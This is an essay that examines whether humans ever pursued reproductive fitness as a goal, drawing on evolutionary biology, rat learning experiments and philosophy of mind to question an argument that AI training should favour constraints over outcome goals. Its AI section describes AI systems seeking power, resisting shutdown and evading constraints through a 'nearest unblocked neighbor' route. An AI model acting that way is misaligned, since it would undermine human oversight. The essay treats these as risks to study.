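# Whether Humans Ever Had Fitness as a Goal to Lose

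## The comparison between evolved constraints and the pursuit of fitness

Natural selection shaped human motives as well as human bodies, and it influenced what people find sweet, frightening, attractive or disgusting. People now live in conditions very unlike those in which most of that shaping happened, so they offer a rare chance to see what happens to motives when the surroundings change. This interests researchers in AI safety, the field concerned with keeping artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, because training an AI system resembles selection in one respect. Both processes favour certain behaviour in one set of conditions, and what they produce then acts in others.

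Some conclude from the human case that prohibitions hold up better than aims, because people still recoil from incest but have stopped trying to leave as many descendants as they can. An obvious reply is that people never had that aim.

### Selection and fitness

Selection requires only that organisms in a population differ in some respects, that offspring resemble their parents in those respects, and that some variants leave more offspring than others. The variants that leave more offspring then become more common. The biologist Richard Lewontin gave the standard statement of these conditions, which *The selfish machine*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes as the bare minimum for selection. None of them requires foresight or an organism that understands what is happening.

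Fitness is the expected reproductive success of a heritable design relative to its rivals. The definition uses expected success because actual success also depends on luck, and lightning can kill a deer with an excellent design. It is relative because selection depends on differences between designs. Suppose one variant in a simple asexual population averages 2.2 surviving offspring and its only rival averages 2.0. The ratio of the first variant to the second then grows by 10% each generation, so if the first starts at 1% of the population, it makes up half after about 48 generations. Doubling both averages would not speed this up, because the ratio between them would stay the same.

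Counting only an organism's own offspring ignores its relatives, which carry many of the same genes. In 1964 the biologist W. D. Hamilton proposed a wider measure, inclusive fitness, which Birch (2017) explains in *The inclusive fitness controversy*. The calculation starts with the number of adult offspring an individual produces and removes whatever the help or harm of others contributed to that number. It then adds the individual's effects on the number of offspring that others produce, each multiplied by the individual's relatedness to the organism affected (a half for full siblings, a quarter for half-siblings, an eighth for first cousins). The subtraction prevents double counting, so a chick that exists only because an uncle helped counts toward the uncle's inclusive fitness but not the father's.

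From this comes Hamilton's rule, the condition under which selection favours a trait that costs its bearer offspring and gives offspring to someone else:

rB > C

Here r is the relatedness between the actor and the recipient, B is the number of offspring the recipient gains, and C is the number the actor gives up.

For example, some male wild turkeys court in pairs, with one helping a dominant male instead of courting for himself. According to the science journalist Susan Milius, the biologist Alan Krakauer found that the average dominant male fathered six more chicks with a partner's help than he would have alone, while males who courted alone averaged barely one chick each. The partners were probably brothers and half-brothers, with about half of their genes identical. If r is about 0.5, B is 6 and C is about 1, then rB is about 3, which is more than C. rB is also greater than C for half-brothers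 (0.25 × 6 = 1.5) but not for cousins (0.125 × 6 = 0.75), so selection would work against a turkey who gave up courting to help a cousin.

The margins can be much thinner than that. *Helping in cooperatively breeding long-tailed tits* tested the rule on small birds that help raise the broods of others. Helpers survive less well, a loss of 0.0287 in the paper's unit of "genetic equivalents", and their average relatedness to the brood is only 0.16. The rule still holds because a brood has nearly nine chicks and help improves the prospects of each. On the paper's figures, the benefit weighted by relatedness is a little under 0.05, which is more than the loss.

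Turkeys don't multiply anything by 0.5. A male disposed to court beside the male he grew up with would get the same result without the calculation. The dispute about human goals depends on the difference between making such a calculation and having such a disposition.

Hamilton's rule also has limits. Birch explains that in its most general form it is close to a tautology, like the statement that a candidate wins the American presidency if and only if that candidate wins more than 269 electoral votes. The rule is therefore useful for sorting explanations but poor at making predictions. Inclusive fitness, taken as a property of one individual, makes sense only if the effects that different individuals have on each other's offspring add up. Birch thinks this is roughly true under the weak selection that builds complex traits, and also reports that several leading theorists regard inclusive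 fitness as the design objective of social adaptation. So there is respectable support for speaking of a single outcome that selection favours, provided that this isn't taken to imply a mind pursuing it.

### Adaptations, proxy drives and constraints

An adaptation is a trait that exists because it raised the fitness of ancestors who had it. Blinking is an adaptation because ancestors whose eyelids shut when something flew at their faces kept their sight more often. A trait's function is the past effect that explains why selection kept it, so the function of blinking is to protect the eye. Not every trait has a function in this sense. Blood is red because haemoglobin is red, but selection kept haemoglobin because it carries oxygen.

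Some adaptations are motives, such as the taste for sweetness. When calories were scarce, ancestors who liked sugar ate more ripe fruit and left more descendants. Those descendants still have the taste and can now easily get ice cream. The taste for sweetness is a proxy drive, a motive to seek something that correlated with higher fitness in ancestral conditions, meaning the recurring features of the past environments that shaped the trait. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Thou Art Godshatter* gives a reason why motives took this form. Animals learned from reward for millions of years before any of them could reason about distant consequences, and the rewards came from events that correlated reliably with reproduction. An animal without foresight could learn from a sweet taste, but not from how many grandchildren it later had.

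Drives also differ in whether they are directed at an act or an outcome. Someone with an itch has an act-directed drive, because they want only to scratch. A parent's desire for a feverish child to get well is outcome-directed. The parent will try a cold cloth, then a doctor, then a different doctor, because they want the child to recover and are not set on any particular treatment.

A constraint is a disposition *not* to perform a type of act, even when the act would serve one's other aims. A commenter on the essay *Foom and doom 2* gives disgust at picking up insects as a clear everyday example. Many people want a beetle out of the kitchen but can't bring themselves to touch it. The commenter adds that this constraint is narrow, because the same people will happily get someone else to pick the beetle up. Reluctance to murder is a less clear example, because most people also care about an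 outcome, namely what happens to the victim.

### The comparison in five premises

With those terms in hand, the comparison goes like this:

1. Evolution selected humans for an outcome, reproductive fitness.
2. It also left people with constraints on action, such as the aversion to incest.
3. In modern conditions the constraints still bind, while people have few children.
4. Therefore constraints outlast outcome-directed goals when conditions change.
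5. Therefore AI training should rely on constraints more than on goals about outcomes.

This argument is a reconstruction. No author seems to have published all of it, although its parts are easy to find separately. The pseudonymous blogger dynomight, in *Indirect lessons from human alignment*, lays out the familiar argument that evolution failed because it optimized people for reproductive fitness, but people do what feels good instead and birth rates are falling. That covers premise 1 and the second half of premise 3. The usual conclusion is that instilling any goal in an intelligent system is hard, and Yudkowsky and Nate Soares take the same warning from evolution. It does not support constraints. Work such as *The evolution of incest avoidance mechanisms* covers premise 2, describing how living together in early childhood dampens later sexual interest. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025),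 in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, defends something close to premise 5, but on grounds unrelated to incest or birth rates.

Put in a row, the premises show a gap. Premise 4 is about *goals* that fail to last. Premise 1 is about what selection favoured, and selection can favour an outcome without anybody wanting it, as the turkeys show. To get from one to the other the argument needs an extra premise, which its users tend to leave unspoken:

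1a. Humans at some point had fitness as a goal.

The step from 4 to 5 is also large, because it goes from one species with one history to machines that engineers train on purpose. But that step matters only if 4 holds.

### Why the conclusion would matter for AI

Premise 5 would be good news if it were true and well supported. Many safety researchers expect a capable AI system that pursues some outcome without limit to seek power as a means, because money, computing resources and freedom from interference help bring about almost any outcome. Carlsmith traces this incentive to two features of such a system. It cares about consequences, which power helps it bring about, and it has a time horizon long enough for power to become useful.

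A flat prohibition on lying is a motive concerned with actions. An agent with this motive rejects any option that involves a lie, even when refusing now will predictably lead it to tell five lies later, because it is not trying to minimise the total. Carlsmith wants much of AI safety to rest on motives of this kind, above all on a disposition to reject what he calls rogue behaviour, such as resisting shutdown or taking power from humans.

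He doesn't think this solves the problem. People will want AI systems to pursue some long-run results, and a system told to make money without breaking the law has a harder time making money. The constraint therefore has to hold even when the system's other goals favor breaking it. It can fail through what researchers call the "nearest unblocked neighbor," where a system that can't lie finds another route to the same end that doesn't count as lying. Getting a friend to deal with the beetle is an example. Whether training can instill constraints that survive such pressure, in conditions the training never covered, is an open and rather urgent question. That makes it appealing to study a natural experiment in which constraints appear to have lasted for a very long time.

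### The objection in three steps

**No human pursued fitness.** This step contradicts premise 1a and the idea that low birth rates show that humans lost a goal. Carlsmith notes that selection could not have aimed human motives at inclusive fitness, because humans had no such concept until recently. *The Evolution of Moral Cognition* makes the stronger claim that a general-purpose mind, without programs specialized for particular social domains, could not compute which of its current options will maximize its offspring in the distant future.

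That argument may prove less than it seems to. A chess player can aim to win without being able to compute the best move, and *Thou Art Godshatter* grants that a creature reasoning purely from reproductive consequences is possible in principle. But the objection needs only the historical claim that selection never built such a creature, and even people who disagree about the lessons of evolution largely agree on that. Soares, in *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, calls it "hopefully uncontroversial" that humans are not maximizing inclusive fitness, while allowing that many of them care a lot about having children. His remark is about present-day people, and the objection has to cover their ancestors too. Still, nobody could state inclusive fitness as a goal before 1964, so it would be odd if hunter-gatherers had held it.

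**The sex drive is itself act-directed.** If fitness was never the goal, perhaps a real motive can replace it in the comparison. Sex is the natural candidate because it is the drive most closely tied to reproduction. The objector answers that people want the act itself, whether or not a child follows. This objection targets premise 4, which divides the human evidence into constraints and outcome-directed goals. If the objector is right about sex, the main example of an outcome-directed goal is actually a motive about acts, and we have not yet learned anything from the human case about how well outcome-directed goals last.

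Premise 3 relies on a contrast between the aversion to incest, which held, and the pursuit of fitness, which supposedly gave way. But contraception did not make people lose interest in sex. Dynomight scored how strongly modern people still pursue seven motives that plausibly served reproduction in ancestral conditions, with 10 meaning undiminished. Finding and keeping company with attractive partners got 8, and the average was 8.2. Dynomight admits that the scores are invented, so they carry no more weight than one observant person's impression. In *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*, Kaj Sotala similarly writes that humans are "mostly continuing to optimize for those same things" that selection favoured in them. If that's right, the aversion to incest and the desire for sex have both survived, and premise 3 compares a motive that people have with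 fitness, an outcome they never had in mind.

The claim about sex is the most debatable of the three, but the objection depends on it less than it may seem to. If the sex drive is in fact outcome-directed, such as a desire for intimacy or for a particular partner by whatever means will get it, then an outcome-directed drive has lasted about as well as the constraints have. Premise 4 would then face a counterexample rather than merely lack support.

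A defender of the comparison can still point to a real difference in what the two motives now bring about. The aversion to incest still prevents inbreeding, which is why selection kept it, whereas sexual desire produces no children when people use contraception. But premise 4 was a claim about which motives last, not about their effects. Whether this weaker contrast is enough for the defender depends on what it takes to have a goal and what would count as losing one.

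## What it means to have a goal and to lose one

A male turkey that helps his brother court does roughly what he would do if he were trying to maximize his inclusive fitness. Whether inclusive fitness is his goal depends on what "goal" means. A biologist may mean the function that a trait has because of its history. A philosopher or an economist may mean only that an animal behaves as if it were maximizing something. Psychologists who train rats usually mean an outcome that the animal represents and works to bring about. The turkey can have a goal in one of these senses and lack it in the others, and losing a goal means something different in each.

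### Function and as-if maximization

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* gives the philosopher Karen Neander's exact definition of function as a past effect. The function of a part of an organism is to do whatever parts of that type did that contributed to the inclusive fitness of the organism's ancestors and so caused selection to favour the genes responsible. A part can therefore have a function it is unable to perform. A pineal gland that cannot make melatonin still has the function of making it, which is why a doctor would call the gland defective. A function can also go unfulfilled nearly all the time. *Teleosemantics* (Papineau, 2016) gives the example of sperm, almost all of which die without fertilizing an egg. Fertilization is still their function because the rare successes explain why males make sperm.

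The philosopher Ruth Millikan, who did much to develop this approach, has used "biological purpose" as another term for function. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this as a metaphor, and a purpose of this kind requires no mind. In this sense, the purpose of the turkey's feathers is to keep him warm, and the purpose of his disposition to court beside his brother is to help his brother have more offspring.

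As-if maximization concerns what an organism does, whatever its history. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called one way of predicting behaviour the intentional stance. You treat a thing as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predict that it will do whatever serves those wants. Dennett held that if this works reliably, there is no further fact about whether the thing *really* has beliefs and desires. Millikan (2021), in *Reading Mother Nature's Mind*, disagrees. She treats natural design as more basic, so attributing a desire to an animal is a guess about what some part of it was designed to do, and that guess can be wrong even when the predictions are right.

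The biologist Alan Grafen has tried to prove mathematically when selection will produce organisms that act as if they were maximizing their inclusive fitness. The philosopher Samir Okasha argues that it makes sense to treat an organism as an agent only if its traits have a "unity of purpose", meaning that they evolved to contribute to the same overall end. A gene that kills the sperm that lack it breaks this unity, because it spreads at the expense of the organism that carries it.

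None of this implies that an organism has fitness in mind. Tooby and Cosmides (1990), in *The Past Explains the Present*, accept talk of fitness-maximizers as a thought experiment but consider it false if taken literally. They think the mistake comes from confusing how selection works with how minds work. Selection works through a kind of feedback, and some minds also contain feedback mechanisms, so people can wrongly assume that minds pursue whatever selection favours.

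Everyone says that a chess program is trying to win, even though all it does is execute instructions. The program contains a number for how good each position is and chooses moves by comparing those numbers. Nobody has found anything in a turkey that plays this role for inclusive fitness, so the chess program doesn't support a critic who could argue that executing adaptations is likewise how a turkey tries to maximize fitness.

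### Testing for a represented goal

A represented goal is a state of affairs that an agent represents and adjusts its behaviour to bring about. *GOALIATH*, a paper on the theory of goal-directed behaviour, gives two criteria that the psychologists Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson proposed for recognizing such a goal. The agent must show that it knows how its behaviour affects the outcome (the belief criterion) and that it wants the outcome (the desire criterion). Two experiments can show whether rats meet these criteria.

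One test is outcome devaluation. Adams and Dickinson published the original version in 1981, and Klossek, Yu and Dickinson (2011) summarize the design in *Choice and goal-directed behavior in preschool children*. Rats learned to press a lever for one kind of food, while another kind arrived from time to time whether or not they pressed. Then, away from the lever, the experimenters paired one of the foods with an injection that makes rats ill, so some rats developed an aversion to the food they had pressed for and others to the free food. When the lever was available again, the first group pressed it significantly less than the others.

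Every rat had developed an aversion to one of the foods, so illness alone can't explain the difference. The experimenters delivered no food during the test, so the rats couldn't have learned then that pressing now produced a revolting pellet. They had to combine two things they had learned on separate occasions, that the lever produced this food and that this food was now revolting.

The method also works without illness. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, the experimenters gave mice access to a flavoured drink for 45 minutes before the test. Mice with little training then pressed less if this was the drink they had worked for than if it was another flavour.

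More training changes the result. In 1982 Adams gave some rats 100 rewarded presses and others 500 before devaluing the food. The rats with 100 cut back, whereas the rats with 500 pressed just as much whether or not their food had been devalued. Psychologists call this persistent pressing a habit, which *Goals and Habits in the Brain* (Dolan and Dayan, 2013) describes as behaviour established by past rewards that no longer depends on the current value of the result. Before the devaluation both groups pressed the lever for food, so observing that could not have distinguished them.

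Having to choose between outcomes seems to help keep an act tied to its outcome, so repetition isn't the only thing that matters. Klossek, Yu and Dickinson taught 42 preschool children to touch pictures of two butterflies on a screen, each of which played clips from a different cartoon. Half of the children always had both butterflies to choose from, and the other half saw one at a time. All of them then watched one of the cartoons repeatedly. In a test where neither butterfly played anything, the children who had been able to choose favoured the butterfly for the cartoon they hadn't just watched. The others showed no such preference, although they had seen about as many clips of each cartoon.

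The other experiment is contingency degradation, which leaves the food as good as ever and removes the reason to press for it. Suppose a pellet arrives in 5% of the seconds in which a rat presses and never at other times. The experimenter then starts releasing free pellets, until one also arrives in 5% of the seconds without a press. As Balleine, in *Corticostriatal Intrusions*, explains, the experiment depends on the relation between two probabilities:

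p(outcome | action) and p(outcome | no action)

Once a rat is as likely to get food without pressing a lever as by pressing it, pressing makes no difference, and a rat that knows this should stop. If the experimenter makes food even more likely without a press, each press reduces the rat's chance of getting food, and it should stop even faster. Animals whose actions are goal-directed respond in both ways, while animals acting from habit keep pressing. Goal-directed animals also respond selectively, so breaking the link between a lever and its pellets doesn't change how often they pull a chain that produces something else.

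Habits and goal-directed actions also depend on different brain circuits. Balleine reports that when researchers inactivate one part of a rat's striatum, a structure deep in the brain, a well-practised habit becomes sensitive again to the value of the food. When they inactivate a neighbouring part, a goal-directed action turns into a habit at once. So the overtrained rats probably still knew what the lever was for, but that knowledge had stopped controlling their pressing.

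A rat that passes these tests very likely has a represented goal, but a rat can fail them for several reasons. Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, trained thirsty rats to perform two actions in sequence for sugar water, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever. After a single bout of illness, the rats performed the second action less but not the first. They cut back on the first only if they had tasted the sugar water again since the illness. A rat that hadn't tasted it again would have appeared to be acting out of habit, when it may have still been pursuing the sugar water because it hadn't yet learned that it no longer liked it.

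People are harder to test. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) reports five attempts to produce habits in people through long training. In one attempt, 74 students learned to press foot pedals to avoid unpleasant shocks to their wrists, some with 6 training trials and others with 99. The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist and told the students they had done so. Longer training did not produce stronger habits in this attempt or in the other four. *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* (Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2025) reports that the other test also failed to detect habits forming in people.

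Researchers can also mistake goal-directed actions for habits. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, warn that this happens when an experiment doesn't devalue the reward enough, presumably because the participants still want it. Turner and Balleine (2023), in *Stimulus control of habits*, note that the field has no established positive test for a habit, so failing a test for a goal is not enough to show that an action is a habit. People who keep doing something after its apparent point has gone may still have a goal in doing it.

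### A thermostat and a digger wasp

A thermostat set to 20 degrees has a function, though that function comes from its makers and not from natural selection. You can also predict its behaviour with the intentional stance, by supposing that it wants the room at 20 degrees and believes the room is at 17. It even fits Tooby and Cosmides's description of goal-seeking mechanisms in the mind, which regulate behaviour until an internally represented state of the world comes about.

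A thermostat would pass one of the rat tests and fail the other. If you turn the dial down to 15, it turns the heating off immediately, much as a rat stops working for food it no longer likes. But if an electrician wires it to the air conditioner by mistake, the room gets colder and the thermostat keeps the air conditioner on all winter. It has a target but no knowledge of how its actions affect the room's temperature, so it meets at most half of Heyes and Dickinson's requirements.

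The digger wasp stocks its burrow with paralysed crickets for its larvae to eat. It drags a cricket to the entrance, leaves it there, goes inside to inspect the burrow, then comes out and pulls the cricket in. When the French naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre moved the cricket a short distance while a wasp was inside, the wasp brought it back to the entrance and went in to inspect the burrow again. Fabre repeated this about forty times with the same result.

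The routine's function is to feed the larvae, and if nobody interferes, the wasp behaves as if it wanted a well-stocked burrow with no intruders in it. But rechecking a burrow that was empty a minute ago is of very little use, and by the fortieth check it is useless. The cricket's position at the entrance seems to trigger the inspection, as the sight of the lever triggers pressing in an overtrained rat. The repeated inspections are good evidence that an animal can serve a function without representing it. They are poor evidence about wasps in general, because Fabre also found a colony whose wasps gave up inspecting after two or three rounds and dragged the cricket straight in.

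### The frog and the desire for sex

A frog snaps at any small, dark, moving object. The object is usually a fly, but a frog will also swallow lead shot rolled past it. The function of snapping is to feed the frog, and philosophers disagree about whether this function settles what the frog's visual signal represents.

Millikan thinks the signal that makes a frog snap represents frog food. On her theory, a signal represents the condition that had to hold for it to be useful, and snapping helped ancestral frogs only when food was there. On this view, a frog that swallows shot has made a mistake. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Neander and Peter Schulte object that this fits badly with the science of vision, in which the brain represents an object's visible features before any invisible property such as food value. If the signal represents only a small dark moving thing,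 the frog that swallows shot saw correctly but was unlucky.

The same disagreement arises over desires. Selection favoured the desire for sex because sex led to children, so perhaps it is a desire for children, whatever the people who have it believe. Papineau's earlier work supports this reading, since he held there that a desire is for whatever effect it has the biological purpose of producing. If the purpose of sexual desire is to produce children, then someone who has sex while on the pill is like the frog with a mouthful of shot, because the desire is unfulfilled even though the person feels satisfied.

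A story by the philosopher Paul Pietroski shows what this answer commits one to. The kimu are colour-blind creatures until a mutation gives some of them a pleasant sensation in response to red. These kimu climb the nearest hill every morning to see the sunrise. This happens to keep them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads for that reason alone. Most people would say that the kimu like red. On Millikan's theory, their brains represent a place with fewer snorf, and she accepts this consequence. But if someone plants a red flag in a crowd of snorf, the kimu will eagerly approach it. A kimu may never have seen a snorf and might not recognize one. The philosopher Carolyn Price defends Millikan by arguing that avoiding predators is a better reason to climb a hill than seeing something red. That may be so, but Millikan's theory makes it very hard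 to understand why the kimu approach the flag.

Papineau's later account also bases content on function but leads to the opposite answer. A heart has the function of pumping blood, and through that, of circulating oxygen and keeping the animal alive. If the lungs fail and no oxygen circulates, the heart has still done its own job. Similarly, a desire for water has done its job once water is in the body, even if a faulty stomach keeps the water from doing any good. Papineau calls this job the component's specific function, meaning the most immediate effect it is there to produce. He lists sex, water and social esteem as things that motives aim at, and denies that such motives aim at survival and reproduction. On this account, people who have sex with contraception get what they wanted.

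Papineau's account leaves open exactly which effect the sex drive aims at, because some effects are more immediate than sex, such as touch or orgasm. The answer depends on how one divides the mind into components, and it affects whether the drive aims at an act or an outcome. But choosing a more immediate effect would only move the drive's content further from reproduction. The narrower answer is also better if the purpose of attributing goals is to predict what an agent will do in new conditions, since we can predict where the kimu will run from the goal "red" but not from "away from snorf".

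Someone can still accept the wider answer, but it won't help the comparison between constraints and goals. If sexual desire counts as a desire for reproduction because of its history, people who use contraception have that desire as much as their ancestors did. Humans would then have had something close to fitness as a goal and would not have lost it.

### What losing a goal involves

New surroundings do not change the past, so they cannot remove a function from an animal that already has it. An eye in a dark cave still has the function of seeing. But lineages do lose functions. An emu's vestigial wings no longer have the function of flight, even though selection shaped its ancestors' forelimbs for flying. To allow for this, some philosophers tie function to recent selection. On this view, new surroundings can end a function indirectly, if selection stops maintaining the trait for its old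 effect. This happens to a lineage over generations and need not involve any change in an individual animal's mind.

As-if maximization can end suddenly. Newly hatched sea turtles crawl towards the brightest part of the horizon, which on a dark beach is the sea, so they behave as if they wanted to reach the water. If someone builds a brightly lit hotel behind the beach, the hatchlings crawl towards that instead. An observer can no longer predict their behaviour by supposing that they want to reach the water, even though their brains work the same way as before. More generally, Tooby and Cosmides point out that, luck aside, behaviour is adaptive now only to the extent that the present resembles the past in the ways the adaptation depends on.

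An agent loses a represented goal only if its mind changes. The rats in the 1981 experiment lost one when the food they had worked for became revolting to them. Rats in a contingency experiment also stop pressing, but they still want the food and have only dropped a means of getting it. Adams's rats that had already made 500 presses kept pressing for food they no longer liked. Behaviour can therefore stop while the goal remains, or continue after the goal has gone, so a count of lever presses doesn't by itself show whether a rat has lost a goal, and the same is true of a count of births for people.

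This leaves two things to measure in human motives. *Persistence* is whether a drive or constraint still operates in people after conditions have changed. *Service of function* is whether it still produces the effect that selection kept it for. Near the hotel, the hatchlings' attraction to light persists completely but no longer serves its function. The two measures are not independent, because a drive has to persist to serve its function, though it can persist without serving it.

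They also call for different evidence. To tell whether a drive persists, one would look at whether people still pursue the thing when they can, and what they will give up for it. To tell whether a constraint persists, one would look at whether they still refuse when the act would benefit them. To tell whether a drive still serves an effect, one needs evidence about the effect itself and an estimate of how often the drive produced it in ancestral conditions. The estimate matters because a low rate of success may be normal, as it is for sperm.

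The comparison between constraints and goals uses a different standard for each. The test for the aversion to incest is whether people still have it, while the test for the pursuit of fitness is whether people's drives still lead to children. If the standard is persistence, the aversion should be compared with the drives themselves, whether or not they still lead to children. If the standard is function, the comparison also has to include how much inbreeding the aversion still prevents.

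## Whether selection has a target, and why it builds drives for nearer things

The comparison between constraints and goals assumes that evolution selected humans for reproductive success. Most critics accept this premise and deny only that anyone ever wanted what selection favoured. Kaj Sotala also rejects the premise. If fitness was never the target of selection, then the fact that people don't pursue fitness is not a failure of selection.

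### Fitness as a measurement

The main example in Sotala's essay, alternatively titled *Evolution suggests robust rather than fragile generalization of alignment properties*, is a breeder who likes pale moths. The breeder starts with 100 peppered moths. For simplicity, a single gene sets their colour, with two versions, or alleles, one light and one dark. Every moth carries two copies of the gene, so there are 200 copies, 120 light and 80 dark (frequencies of 0.6 and 0.4). The breeder lets every moth with two light copies breed, along with three quarters of those with one of each and half of those with two dark copies. Each moth that breeds passes on 100 copies of the gene.

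| Moth's two copies | Moths | Moths that breed | Light copies passed on | Dark copies passed on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both light | 36 | 36 | 3,600 | 0 |
| One of each | 48 | 36 | 1,800 | 1,800 |
| Both dark | 16 | 8 | 0 | 800 |
| Total | 100 | 80 | 5,400 | 2,600 |

The light allele had 120 copies and now has 5,400, so its fitness is 5,400 / 120 = 45. The dark allele went from 80 copies to 2,600, so its fitness is 32.5. The frequency of the light allele rises from 0.6 to 0.675. Average fitness will rise too. If the moths mate at random and the breeder's taste stays the same, about 84 of every 100 moths in the next generation will get to breed, compared with 80 in this one.

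It would still be odd to say the breeder is optimizing the moths for fitness. The breeder wants pale moths, and the numbers 45 and 32.5 only measure how strongly this preference favours one allele over the other. If the breeder had preferred dark moths, the dark allele would have had the higher number. Sotala then replaces the breeder with birds that eat the moths they can see. The equations don't change, so Sotala thinks it is more precise to say that selection favoured a colour than that it favoured fitness. The favoured colour also changes. Dark moths spread in England when factory soot made them harder to see, and pale ones came back when the pollution fell.

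Selection doesn't always raise average fitness. Sotala uses an example from a textbook in which some bushes evolve trunks and shade their neighbours. The neighbours weaken and die, which leaves more water and nutrients for the plants with trunks, so trees replace bushes. But a trunk uses energy that could have gone into fruit. Once every plant is a tree, they all shade each other, and the population produces less fruit than the bushes did. Biologists call this frequency-dependent selection, because the value of the trait depends on how many others have it.

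Selection can even bring a population back to where it started. Bacteria that make both a toxin and its antidote do well while they have vulnerable rivals to kill. After the rivals die out, making the toxin wastes energy, so selection removes it. The antidote is then a waste too, and selection removes that as well. Once no bacterium has the antidote, making the toxin gives an advantage again.

The commenter leogao accepted most of these facts but objected to the step from the breeder to the birds, arguing that the same equations describe both cases but the causes run in opposite directions. The breeder starts with a preference, which could be chosen at random, and that preference determines which moths reproduce. In the wild, the surroundings come first, and a colour spreads because it helps moths survive and reproduce in them.

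Leogao is right about this. The breeder would keep choosing pale moths whatever colour hid them best, whereas natural selection would switch to another colour as soon as it left more survivors. We can't detect this difference by counting copies. Ancestors whose haemoglobin carried oxygen also had red blood, so the count of descendants is the same for both properties, and we have to look at the causes to see that selection favoured the first. So Sotala's "specific traits" depend on the same causal fact that leogao points to.

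The trees are consistent with this, because fitness is relative to rivals, and at each stage the plants with trunks reproduced more than the bushes beside them. The example refutes a separate claim, that selection makes a population better off.

But this does little to support the comparison between constraints and goals. Leogao compared evolution to the training of AlphaGo, a program that learned to play the board game Go. A tactic may work early in training and stop working once the program's opponents learn to defend against it, although winning counts throughout. Sotala replied that the bacteria are more like a program that gets rewarded for winning, then for losing, then for winning again. That seems mistaken, since survival and reproduction count throughout for the bacteria, and the toxin is a tactic. Leogao then predicted that AlphaGo has no abstract drive to win, only separate drives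 for the situations that come up in Go. Sotala expected the same, but thought training would have pushed all of those drives towards victory.

So both accept that a process can consistently favour one thing and still produce something that does not represent it as a goal. Sotala's criticism does not refute the premise that evolution selected humans for reproductive success, but this gives no support to the further premise that humans had fitness as a goal. On Sotala's account, selection gave people several separate desires that lead to children, and infanticide among foragers shows that people have long weighed children against other things. This leaves the question of why selection would build a collection of drives when a single desire for descendants looks simpler.

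### What an animal can know when it has to choose

Ancestral humans had no concept of a gene, but they could perhaps have wanted descendants. In *From Evolution to Behavior*, Cosmides and Tooby (1987) argue that even that desire would have been useless as a guide to action. They simplify fitness to the number of grandchildren a creature has at the end of its life, then ask how a creature that cared only about this number would decide whether to eat fruit or faeces.

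A creature whose only goal was fitness couldn't decide between eating fruit and faeces by trying both and comparing, because it has only one life. If it ate fruit and had nine grandchildren, it still wouldn't know whether faeces would have given it twelve, and the result would arrive two generations after the meal. It could watch others, but their lives differ in countless ways besides diet, and it would have to keep track of all of them. Creatures that ran these experiments would also tend to die out, leaving none to observe. Going by smell would work, but nothing smells bad in itself, and dung flies find the smell of faeces attractive. A creature that finds it disgusting already has a preference that selection built in.

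There are also far too many possible actions to evaluate. Someone facing a tiger could run, climb, sing or do many other things, and has no time to estimate how many grandchildren each would lead to. People who feel an immediate urge to flee, fight or hide don't have to consider the irrelevant actions.

Cosmides and Tooby apply the same reasoning to incest. A woman who conceives a child with her brother and then miscarries has no good way to tell that their kinship was the cause, because many other things happened to her around the same time. Even if she worked it out, she might draw the wrong general lesson. Having sex with relatives reduces fitness, but so does failing to help them when helping would take little effort, or visiting them while carrying an infectious disease. No single signal of error covers all three cases, so people need a separate disposition for each, and each disposition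 needs a cue that an ancestor could perceive, such as having grown up with someone.

Selection favoured both the aversion to incest and the taste for fruit because of their effects on descendants, but both respond to something much more immediate. Fitness therefore explains the aversion just as well as it explains the taste, even though the comparison treats the aversion as a constraint and contrasts it with a lost goal.

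Selection doesn't require inference, so it avoids the problem a creature would face in working out which foods improve its fitness. Over thousands of generations and a great many meals, differences in reproduction too small for any one animal to notice still changed which tastes became common.

The argument applies only to a creature that must learn from its own experience what promotes fitness, not to one that already has a good theory of it. Someone who knows about parasites can refuse a dirty meal because of what it might do to their chances of having grandchildren. Cosmides and Tooby also conclude that the mind contains a great many complex, specialized programs, but a general-purpose learner born with a few well-chosen tastes would avoid the difficulty too, so the argument doesn't establish how many programs there are.

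### A small example

An example with invented numbers shows how a cue can be a better guide than experience. Suppose an animal breeds for ten years and lives on one of two fruits each year. It has a 0.6 chance of raising one offspring in a year on the better fruit, and a 0.4 chance on the worse one. The sweeter fruit is the better one in nine out of ten places.

An animal that always eats the sweeter fruit raises on average

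0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.58

offspring a year, or 5.8 in its life.

Its rival has no taste for sweetness. It tries each fruit for a year and then keeps to the one that gave it more offspring, choosing at random if there is a tie. It raises 0.6 + 0.4 = 1 offspring on average over the two trial years. The better fruit yields more offspring in the trial with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, and the two tie with probability 0.48. The animal guesses right in half of the ties, so it settles on the better fruit with probability 0.36 + 0.24 = 0.6. In each of the remaining eight years it raises 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52 offspring on average, which brings its average total to 5.16.

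A cleverer rival wouldn't do much better. Even if it knew both chances from birth, had to learn only which fruit was which, and made the best possible use of every year's result, it would average only about 5.3 offspring. The animal with the sweet tooth leaves about 9% more, which is close to the advantage that took a rare variant to half of a population in 48 generations.

In the same example, if sweetness picked out the better fruit only half of the time, the first animal would average 5.0 and the ideal learner would do better. The cue has to be right in about 65% of places to be worth following. A very long life would also favour the learner, because over 200 breeding years, good and bad luck would average out.

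### Utility functions in economics

Economists have studied the same problem using utility functions, which assign a number to each outcome so that choosing well means picking the option with the highest expected number. In *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, Luis Rayo and Arthur Robson explain why selection would produce a function that values food for its own sake instead of one that counts only offspring. Evolutionary history has established that food helps reproduction, but only the individual knows where food is today. If people inherit a desire for food and use their local knowledge to satisfy it, they can make the best choice without anyone having to combine the two kinds of information.

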